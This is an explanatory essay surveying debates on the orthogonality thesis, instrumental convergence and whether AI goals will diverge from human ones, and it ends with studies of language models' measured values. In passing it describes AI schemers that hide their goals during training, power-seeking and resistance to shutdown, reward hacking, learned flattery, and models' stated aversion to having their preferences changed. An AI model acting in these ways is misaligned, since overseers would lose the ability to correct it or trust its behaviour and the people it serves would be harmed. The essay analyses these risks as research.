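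Some possible designs for a machine as intelligent as a person would store its goal separately from the machinery for planning, so that engineers could replace one goal with another. Neural networks and human brains don't work like this, so for them Armstrong starts with the variety of human goals. Saints, serial killers, accountants and conceptual artists all have human-level intelligence. A machine could have any goal that a person has ever had, if only because it could be a copy of that person's brain.

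People also work hard and cleverly towards goals they don't care about. Somebody with a gun to their head might put all their ingenuity into solving equations or putting sharks into tanks, and the threat wouldn't change how intelligent they are. Armstrong suggests building a machine on the same principle, in which one part would do the thinking and another would punish it unless it made progress towards the chosen goal. The punishing part could be quite stupid, as long as it could measure progress.

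Armstrong separates two ways in which the thesis could fail for machines more intelligent than people. Such machines might be unable to have certain kinds of goals, which he calls incompleteness, or they might all end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but critics usually argue for convergence.

Convergence would have to happen even when the builders tried to prevent it. A team with an immoral goal, for example, would do everything it could to stop its machine from becoming moral, and every such team would have to fail. Armstrong also quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is unfair to anyone who thinks only general intelligence improves goals, but it shows how much the idea of convergence comes from what people associate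 with the word "intelligence".

One of Armstrong's arguments concerns an *oracle*, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose people connected one to a machine of human-level intelligence whose goal was to count sand. Before every decision, the machine could ask the oracle what would happen under each option and choose the one that led to the most counting. Together, the two would act like a superintelligence with the goal of counting sand. The same oracle could serve other goals, just as a navigation app can give directions to different destinations. If the thesis were false, either nobody could build an oracle or nobody could use one for the wrong purposes.

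This argument has two weaknesses. The combined system could consider only the plans its less intelligent part thought to ask about, unless the oracle also suggested plans. The argument also assumes that great skill at prediction can exist without any particular goals, which is close to what it is supposed to prove. Still, most people who reject the orthogonality thesis probably don't think that an oracle would give accurate answers only to those with good goals.

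### When an agent has reason to change its goal

Even if an intelligent agent can have any goal, it may not keep that goal. Miller and his co-authors therefore distinguish a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. The strong version is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak version is that more or less any such combination is possible in *some* environment. They reject only the strong version.

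Their reason comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. Suppose a machine that cares only about making paperclips needs help from a woman called Alice. Her help would yield 100 extra paperclips, and the machine promises her a reward that would use up 10 of them. Once Alice has helped, however, the machine has nothing to gain from giving her the reward. Alice realises this and refuses to help. But if the machine could rewrite its goals so that it cared about keeping promises, and Alice could inspect them, she would help. The machine would end up with 90 more paperclips, so by its original standard it should stop caring only about paperclips.

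Such a change makes sense only if the machine expects it to serve its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. A machine far more powerful than everything around it would not need to impress anyone, so Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to such a machine. A machine with a few strong rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. If many equally powerful machines were competing to survive, they might all abandon most of their original goals and end up with nearly the same ones.

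In these cases intelligence does affect goals, because a more intelligent machine would notice more opportunities to gain by changing its goals. But the changes come from bargaining rather than moral insight. They would protect people only if people had something to bargain with and could tell what the machine really wanted. A superintelligence that people could neither resist nor understand would have much less reason to adopt goals that suited them.

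### Whether general intelligence includes reflection on goals

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, and they agree that a machine with only this kind of intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. But they doubt that it could threaten humanity's existence. They compare it to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, a program that plays superhuman Go but can reason only about the board is like the soldier and poses no threat to humanity. To take over the world, it would need to reason about more than the game, as a general considers more than a single battle.

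Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about superintelligence expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line is arbitrary. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, and they see no reason why a machine that surpasses people in virtually every domain couldn't do the same. If it could, the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses, a general one in the claim that machines will escape our control and an instrumental one in the claim that they could have any goal.

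Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal. He doesn't know how often it would do so, but he thinks it would rarely have a reason to change the goal. Suppose a paperclip-maximising machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, and by that standard the goal it already has is nearly always better.

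There are exceptions, as in the deal with Alice. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI capturing the machine and threatening to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine starts caring about ecosystems. If the machine agrees, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine agrees at once because doing so gets it the most paperclips.

Müller and Cannon object that the usual argument treats some thoughts as "accessible" to AlphaGo+++ and others as not. Häggström replies that "accessible" could mean either that the machine can consider a claim or that it can come to accept it. A superintelligence could consider whether killing everyone would be bad even if it made no difference to the number of games won. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the only sense relevant to the machine's goal, the claim is false. Intelligence helps us avoid false beliefs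 as well as find true ones, so an intelligent machine would reject the claim, just as we reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers two explanations for why humans seem to revise their final goals. Our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after thinking it over. Or reasoning may shape final goals in humans but not in machines, whose training may fix their goals by a separate process. Häggström suggests instead that we don't know clearly what we want, so we try out different aims until one feels right, and other people can influence us easily. A machine that knew exactly what it wanted would not need to try out different aims.

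The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a very intelligent machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its final goal had always been something like "paperclips, until I find a worthier goal", rather than simply paperclips. He acknowledges a weakness in this reply. It assumes that a machine can have a final goal that stays fixed however much it learns, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

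*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan and two co-authors, challenges another step, arguing that an agent isn't being instrumentally irrational if it abandons its goal. One critic explains the argument with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and Marian will stop caring about the wall overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she works towards her goal. On the second day she does no painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing at anything she wants. The critic thinks Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but decides not to press the button.

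The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue, rather than just to paint it for as long as she feels like it. But a machine could have goals of either kind. Southan also explains, in the forum discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, that the paper doesn't predict that machines *will* abandon their goals. If the paper is right, we should be less confident that a paperclip maximiser would go on wanting paperclips. That would not help Müller and Cannon much, since a machine that stopped wanting paperclips for no reason could just as easily start wanting thumbtacks as human welfare. To show that reflection improves goals, they would need to show that it changes them in a particular direction.

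### Moral truth and moral motivation

One place it could lead is to moral truth. Suppose there are objective facts about right and wrong. A superintelligence would presumably discover them, as it would discover facts about physics, and it might then act on them. Häggström calls this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because it requires three things to be true:

- *Moral realism*: some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks of them.
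- *Moral knowledge*: a sufficiently intelligent agent could find out which claims these are. (Häggström's term is "moral cognitivism".)
- *Moral internalism*: anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is therefore motivated to do it.

These views have support among metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is. Dung cites their responses to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. The figures include those who only lean towards a view.

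| Question | For | Against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Is moral internalism true? | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would accept both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). The real share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even when a moral judgement motivates someone, a stronger motive can outweigh it.

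Dung nevertheless grants the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument, and replies with the example of an *amoralist*, someone who understands moral theory well but doesn't care about doing what is right. An amoralist might even be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that when an amoralist calls something wrong, this isn't a sincere moral judgement, because it lacks the motivation that a sincere judgement would involve. On their view, the amoralist is only reporting what other people call wrong.

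The same would be true of a machine. Suppose a superintelligence tells us that killing is wrong, writes a brilliant paper proving it, and then kills everyone. Internalism allows for this. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

An internalist could answer that making sincere moral judgements is itself a mental ability, so a machine without it would not exceed us in every domain and would not be a true superintelligence. But this would only make good motives part of the definition of superintelligence. A machine far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would be just as dangerous if it failed to meet that definition because it didn't care about right and wrong.

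Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A moral superintelligence might then want to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient design. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once considered a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machines would convert the other galaxies. Oxford University Press's article raises a similar worry, that machines built to be friendly might discover some higher purpose and conclude that humans do not matter. Anyone who relies on moral truth to protect us therefore has to assume that what is morally right is also good for humans.

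Intelligence might limit which goals a machine ends up with, but not to a single one. Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that reflection might lead machines to any of several stable goals, depending on the goals they started with. The builders would then have to find out which of these stable goals were good for people, and give the machine initial goals close enough to one of them.

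### Whether learning to think teaches good motives

The philosopher Peter Railton takes a different approach in a 2020 paper that Dung discusses. He suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other. This doesn't require moral facts to have any special power to motivate. If he is right, moral sensitivity might be a deep feature of generally intelligent machines, "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Part of his evidence is that psychopaths tend to have other cognitive deficits.

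Learning to drive is a rough parallel. People learn on streets full of pedestrians, with an instructor beside them, and by the time they can drive well, most are also used to watching out for others. Someone could still, in principle, learn to control a car expertly without caring about pedestrians. Railton similarly suggests that the ordinary way of becoming intelligent may also produce decent motives, though he doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. His suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible, but it would weaken the argument for danger by making premise 4 less likely.

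Dung's main reply is that moral understanding is different from moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and have no wish to do it. This counts against anyone who infers good motives from good moral reasoning, but it may not count against Railton, because being "appropriately responsive" to someone's pain might mean being moved by it as well as noticing it. If the two kinds of learning are entangled, good motives could be part of what the machine learns.

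Dung has a better reply, based on how people train machines. He argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities. Reinforcement learning suggests the opposite, because the same method can train a system to earn almost any reward, provided the reward isn't too rare for the system to learn from. Some systems have become very good at earning points in video games without acquiring the goals their designers intended. They exploited a flaw in the scoring, for example by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended.

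However, these systems are skilled at very little else. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks no matter what it was rewarded for. If not, a machine with such broad ability could have only certain goals. He also notes that his argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways, such as by prediction alone, because it is harder to say what their final goals are or whether they have any. That matters for language models, which learn much of what they know in pretraining. (Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), rejects the separation of intelligence from values altogether.) Railton's suggestion is therefore still open, and settling it will require evidence about how particular kinds of machines learn.

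### What people expect of intelligent machines

Most people seem to expect intelligent machines to have good motives. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. Preregistered means that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. In several of the studies, some participants read about an AI called OmegaAI and others about a man called Tom. They rated the character first when it had very low intelligence, and again after a breakthrough in machine learning (for OmegaAI) or a pill (for Tom) had made it superhumanly intelligent.

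Participants might have called the improved OmegaAI "more moral" only because they thought it would understand morality better. So in later studies, Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and be fair.

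In one of these studies, the boost in intelligence raised ratings of moral competence by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, for both Tom and OmegaAI. It also raised ratings of moral motivation, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. People trusted OmegaAI more as a result, but they didn't trust Tom significantly more. Some of the increase in moral motivation may only mean that a very dim machine doesn't seem to have motives of any kind. But when people in another study were asked directly how the boost would change the agent, they again expected it to become more motivated to do good.

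Participants did not always think a machine they trusted was safe. They rated OmegaAI as slightly less dangerous after the boost than before it, but when asked directly what the boost would do, they expected it to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They may have been thinking of good intentions in one answer and of power in the other.

The five main studies measured what UK participants assume about imaginary machines. Myers and Everett say this doesn't show whether the orthogonality thesis is true. They also point out that expecting more capable AI to behave better could be fairly accurate for today's systems, because developers work hard to train them to behave well. Someone who wrongly credited intelligence for that behavior would also trust a very intelligent system whose developers had skipped the training.

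### Why the thesis is not a reason for pessimism

The opposite mistake is to treat the orthogonality thesis as evidence that superintelligent machines would be hostile. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that the thesis implies a very intelligent system need not be averse to power. But it need not love power either. The thesis would be true whether 99 per cent or 1 per cent of superintelligent machines were kind.

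Armstrong, one of the thesis's most thorough defenders, expects particular teams to build the first advanced AI systems with particular methods, and to aim for a small part of the space of possible goals. They might give a system the goals they intended, fail to, or succeed and then realise that they had chosen badly. He concludes from the thesis that making the system more intelligent won't correct these mistakes. How likely such mistakes are, and whether the resulting goals would conflict with ours, depend on how the teams build the system.

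## Whether the goals of AI are likely to differ from ours

The orthogonality thesis can seem to imply premise 4, the claim that an AI's goals are likely to conflict with ours, partly because of the word "orthogonal". Bostrom was thinking of two axes on a graph, but statisticians also use the word for quantities that are uncorrelated. Someone who reads it that way might conclude that a superintelligence's goals would be random, and therefore almost certainly bad for us.

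That wouldn't follow even if intelligence and goals were completely uncorrelated. We can't infer from a car's top speed which side of the road it will be on, but nearly every car in France drives on the right because of law and habit. Similarly, we might not be able to infer an AI's goals from its intelligence, but we could still learn a good deal about them from the fact that almost no developer wants to wipe out humanity. How much we could learn would depend on how well developers can give an AI the goals they intend.

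People have tried to show that conflict is likely by counting possible goals, by comparing AI training with evolution, and by working out what an agent would need in order to achieve almost any goal.

### Counting possible goals

Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds would form "a small and fairly tight cluster". The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours in it, despite seeming very different, because their brains had the same types of neuron in much the same arrangement. According to the counting argument, a new mind could be anywhere in this space. Only a tiny part of the space contains goals compatible with human survival, so the new mind's goals would probably be incompatible with our survival.

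Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post for the AI Optimists blog. They criticize a version about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training while secretly pursuing other aims. According to this version, training will usually produce schemers because almost any goal could motivate a schemer, but only a few could motivate an honest assistant.

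Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to arithmetic. Researchers trained neural networks to add four-digit numbers, using 992 sums as examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a network could get all 992 examples right while giving any answers to the rest. The number of ways to do this has about 430 million digits, and in practically all of these ways the network fails on new sums. Judging by counting alone, we would expect the networks to fail on new sums, but they learned to add. Networks that fail this way do exist, but ordinary training does not produce them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

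According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is the principle of indifference, the rule that every outcome should get the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with three equal sides is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random straight line is drawn from one point on the circle to another. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

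- If we pick the line's two ends at random, the chance is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If we pick the line's midpoint at random from the area inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

"A random line" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to draw it, and "a random goal" has the same problem.

Several commenters on the two posts defend a more careful kind of counting. Instead of treating all goals as equally likely, they would give more weight to simpler ones, which training may favour. They still expect most of the weight to fall on goals we would dislike, because goals like ours take a lot of specific information to describe. The 2026 post's writer replies that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural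 selection produces legs quite easily because they are useful. We need to know how strongly training selects for the goals we want, and we can't learn that by counting goals.

Training can leave open which goal an AI learns. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post recalls an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When they moved the coin to random positions in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to go to the coin.

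This worked because an agent that ignores the coin gets a low score once the coin moves. But an intelligent system that knew it was in training might have a reason to score well whatever its goal, in which case its score would not reveal that goal. The comparison with arithmetic fails here because a network that can't add will fail a test on new sums, while a competent schemer would pass the same tests as an honest system. But this argument assumes that the system already has some other long-term goal by the time it can plan such a deception. Belrose and Pope put the chance that schemers will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That seems far too confident, since refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a very low one.

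Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a goal has ten features, each either right or wrong. If chance decides each one, all ten will be right once in 1,024 times (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). If training gets each feature right 95 per cent of the time, all ten will be right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Training then makes success about 600 times as likely, but it still fails about 40 per cent of the time.

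Multiplying the probabilities assumes that an error in one feature doesn't change the chance of errors in the others. Real errors might share a cause, such as a badly designed reward. The chance of success would be 95 per cent if all ten features were always right or wrong together, but only 50 per cent if no two errors ever happened together.

The number ten is arbitrary too. If we split the same goal into a hundred features and keep the 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of success falls to about 0.6 per cent, although nothing about the AI has changed. The calculation also counts getting nine features out of ten right as a failure, which makes sense only if small errors in an AI's goals are disastrous.

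### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for behaviour, and that an AI ends up with whatever combination of drives happened to produce that behaviour. A page on the effects of training in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, and most likely a mixture of many such preferences. Any of these could lead it to paint the barn, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI became much more intelligent and could choose its own projects.

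Their main evidence is how animals evolved. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, but it didn't produce animals that care about spreading their genes. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to have offspring would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. An instinct to hide nuts required a much simpler brain and worked well enough. Similarly, our ancestors acquired a taste for sweetness, which led them to nourishing food long before anyone had a concept of nutrition. We still have that taste, but now that people can make sweets, it often leads us to food that is bad for us.

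People also show little interest in spreading their genes for its own sake. There are no long queues to donate at sperm and egg banks. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an informal online poll that asked people whether they would pay $1 to have a million of next year's babies each carry one of their chromosomes. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this would be the genetic equivalent of having about 21,700 children. Nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents said no. (Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the result too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing" in an alley.)

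They think something similar is already happening to AI. Developers often reward language models for answers people like, and models have learned to flatter people, sometimes even people who are losing touch with reality. Helping someone usually earns the same reward as getting them to say they were helped, so training doesn't clearly favour helping.

The analogy is weakest when it compares how natural selection and AI training work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts all of a network's weights directly. They think this makes training more like human learning, which shapes people's values fairly predictably. For example, a child raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably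 agree.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates that a brain changing its connections twice a second makes about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years, while natural selection makes one small adjustment per generation. Natural selection doesn't correct a particular person who learns to like ice cream too much. To repeat evolution's result, AI developers would have to create a system that did billions of times more learning than they did training, and then leave it unsupervised. Pope concludes that people's indifference to spreading their genes is no evidence about AI's goals. That goes a little too far, since systems that keep learning after release could face a milder version of the same problem.

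Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and AI training differ, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (also in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) that the difference makes friendly AI less likely. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Making people really care about their friends was a simple way to make them look like good friends. A neural network can store far more patterns of conversation, so it could learn to sound friendly in almost any situation without being friendly.

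Both sides may be partly right. Direct control over the weights should make an AI's behaviour match its training more closely than human behaviour matches the interests of our genes. But that control doesn't show why the AI behaves as it does, which matters most when it meets a situation unlike any in its training. In the optimists' favour, Carlsmith also notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to care about, whereas language models learn concepts such as honesty early in their training.

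*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders decide which dogs will reproduce, much as developers choose an AI's training data and rewards. The results of dog breeding are fairly reassuring, since many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and those that do were mostly bred for aggression. But superintelligent dogs might still be a problem, because they might replace us with ideal owners who played with them more.

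The size of an AI's errors also matters, because an AI could have a goal that people didn't intend without being dangerous. It might, for example, care slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that training can go wrong, and cites an agent that was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see and did so by putting a bucket over its head. But he argues that the most striking errors come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but someone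 who understood morality without caring about it could have given the same answer.

Barnett and colleagues think that this kind of suspicion makes the pessimists' theory impossible to test. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, we assume they are being generous unless we have specific evidence that they plan to poison everyone. That is reasonable, because we know a lot about coworkers and very few of them are poisoners. We know much less about the motives behind an AI's good behaviour, and comparisons with squirrels, children or dogs can't replace studying the AI itself.

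### What almost any goal would require

Instrumental convergence can lead to conflict even when final goals are very similar. Suppose two hospitals each have an AI whose goal is to save as many of that hospital's patients as possible, and only one donor liver is available. The AIs have good and almost identical final goals, but they both need the same liver. A superintelligence with a harmless goal could likewise come into conflict with people if it needed land, electricity or raw materials that we were using.

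Bostrom thinks a wide range of final goals would give an agent reasons to keep existing, keep its current goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. People might then be in the way, because they could switch the agent off or because they are made of matter it could use.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would be useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

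The argument from usefulness to catastrophe makes several assumptions about what the agent wants. Its goal has to concern the future, since an agent that cares only about answering the current question has little reason to care whether it exists tomorrow. More resources also have to keep helping, which can happen even when the goal is modest. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each check would make it slightly more certain of success. But it would do this endlessly only if checking had no downside that mattered to it and it had nothing better to do, so even a slight dislike of waste might stop it.

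An agent would seize resources only if its other motives were too weak to hold it back and the gain were worth the risk. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent might not try if it had equally powerful rivals or no easy way to obtain and use resources. An AI could therefore have goals very unlike ours and still have no reason to fight us.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically in 2021. In a simplified example, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its preferences, each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three-in-four chance that it will prefer to stay on. More generally, states that leave more options open tend to be preferable under more of the possible sets of preferences.

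Thorstad objects that this is another counting argument. Suppose the machine has another option, Dreamland, a huge network of states where it can only count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more states than all the other options together, so by the same reasoning, most machines would go there and do no harm. If we answer that a sensible machine would see little difference between sheep-counting states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine will do, and we can't use it to predict that the machine will avoid being shut down. Even if the machine did want to keep its options open, it might not want to get rid of people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that getting rid of people could reduce the machine's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

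*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives a more sympathetic analysis. It proves that some kinds of power are useful to most agents that always choose the option with the best expected result by their own standards, even if we know nothing about their final goals. But for many choices, we can't predict which option an agent will take unless we also know how easy it is to please. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome will mainly want protection against a few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes almost everything will want to make its few favourites more likely.

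The prediction is more useful if an AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can achieve almost any goal. It is much less useful in a world with many powerful agents, where seizing power is risky. Also, more power for one agent doesn't always mean less for everyone else. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who suggested different toppings, then each has complete power over the pizza. People would not give way like this about their own survival, so an AI that wanted power over whether they survive would have to take it from them.

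(Nate Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that two leading accounts don't support the dangerous version.)

### Drexler's objection

Premise 4 assumes that a superintelligence would be an agent with final goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, objects that AI safety researchers have taken this for granted. An animal has to keep its one body alive to reproduce, and all its ancestors did so, but AI systems have no such ancestry. Even the "rational agent" of economics and decision theory, which can seem like a neutral model of intelligence, began as an idealised human.

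On this view, we could get very capable AI without building anything like an animal. For example, a city could use one program to predict traffic, another to time the lights and a third to schedule the buses. Each might do its job far better than any person, but none would need to care what happened to the city, or to itself, after it finished.

A program that searches for plans that score well may still not pursue a goal in any general sense. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They doubt that searching through more plans would lead it to blackmail the hospital's managers. They think it would more likely find useless plans that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never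 operate.

The main reply to Drexler is economic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* leaves open whether very capable systems have to be agents, but predicts that people will build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out complicated plans on its own can replace human workers. Developers have already begun building agents, and now test them on entire freelance projects. Drexler's objection may therefore be more useful as advice about what to build than as a prediction of what people will build.

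But an agent doesn't necessarily have the kind of goal that makes instrumental convergence dangerous. A human freelancer can work hard on a client's building for a month and then never think about it again, and an AI agent might do the same. Whether it does depends on how its developers train it and what people use it for, not on its intelligence. Every argument for expecting its goals to conflict with ours also depends on its training and use.

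## How goals change as models become more capable

Developers have released models of many sizes and abilities, so researchers can check whether the more capable ones have different goals. The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measured different properties of those goals. *Coherence* is how well a model's choices fit together, *content* is what the model aims for, which may be good or bad, and *firmness* is how hard the goal is to change. These properties can vary separately. For example, two drivers might both head straight for their destinations, one to visit a friend in hospital and the other to rob a bank, and either might turn round after a single phone call.

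Premise 4 is about what a system's goals are. How coherent and firmly held those goals are affects how much harm bad ones could do, because a system that pursued a harmful goal erratically, or gave it up when asked, would be less dangerous.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied all three properties in 23 language models. They put together 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the descriptions in both orders in case the order affected the answer, and recorded how often the model chose each option. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs,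 a program picked the pairs likely to be most informative.

The researchers then fitted a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the model prefers. One fixed number per outcome could not explain why a model chooses the parrot over some alternative only 80 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore gave each outcome a bell curve of possible values, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is then:

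P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, a new umbrella has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1/√1, or 1, so the model should choose the parrot Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of the time. If the means were equal, it would choose each half the time. The fitting program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the model's choices as closely as possible. If even the best fit predicts the choices badly, the model has no consistent ranking.

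Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, such as preferring the parrot to the umbrella, the umbrella to a book, and the book to the parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Smaller models did so less often, but the utility function still doesn't explain many of the largest models' answers.

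Larger models also had more similar values, perhaps because developers pretrain them on much of the same text. They were generally more averse to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Attitudes to an AI gaining power without force did not change with scale.

Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates are less reliable than the counts of cycles. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This formula often fitted the answers very well. But if a model's choices depend little on the number of lives and slightly favour one country,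 the formula turns that slight preference into a large exchange rate.

To measure how firmly models held their values, the researchers described futures in which a model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed, and had the model compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This is roughly what Bostrom would predict, since an agent that keeps its current goals is more likely to achieve them. But these were answers to a questionnaire, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that models actively resist such changes. They also showed that developers could still change a model's values, by retraining one to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias.

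### Whether preferences extend to new cases

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that ranking a fixed list of options is weak evidence of real values. For example, if Ben would rather have a mediocre generator than a new bicycle, he should also rather have an excellent generator than that bicycle. If he wouldn't, it is hard to say what he likes about generators.

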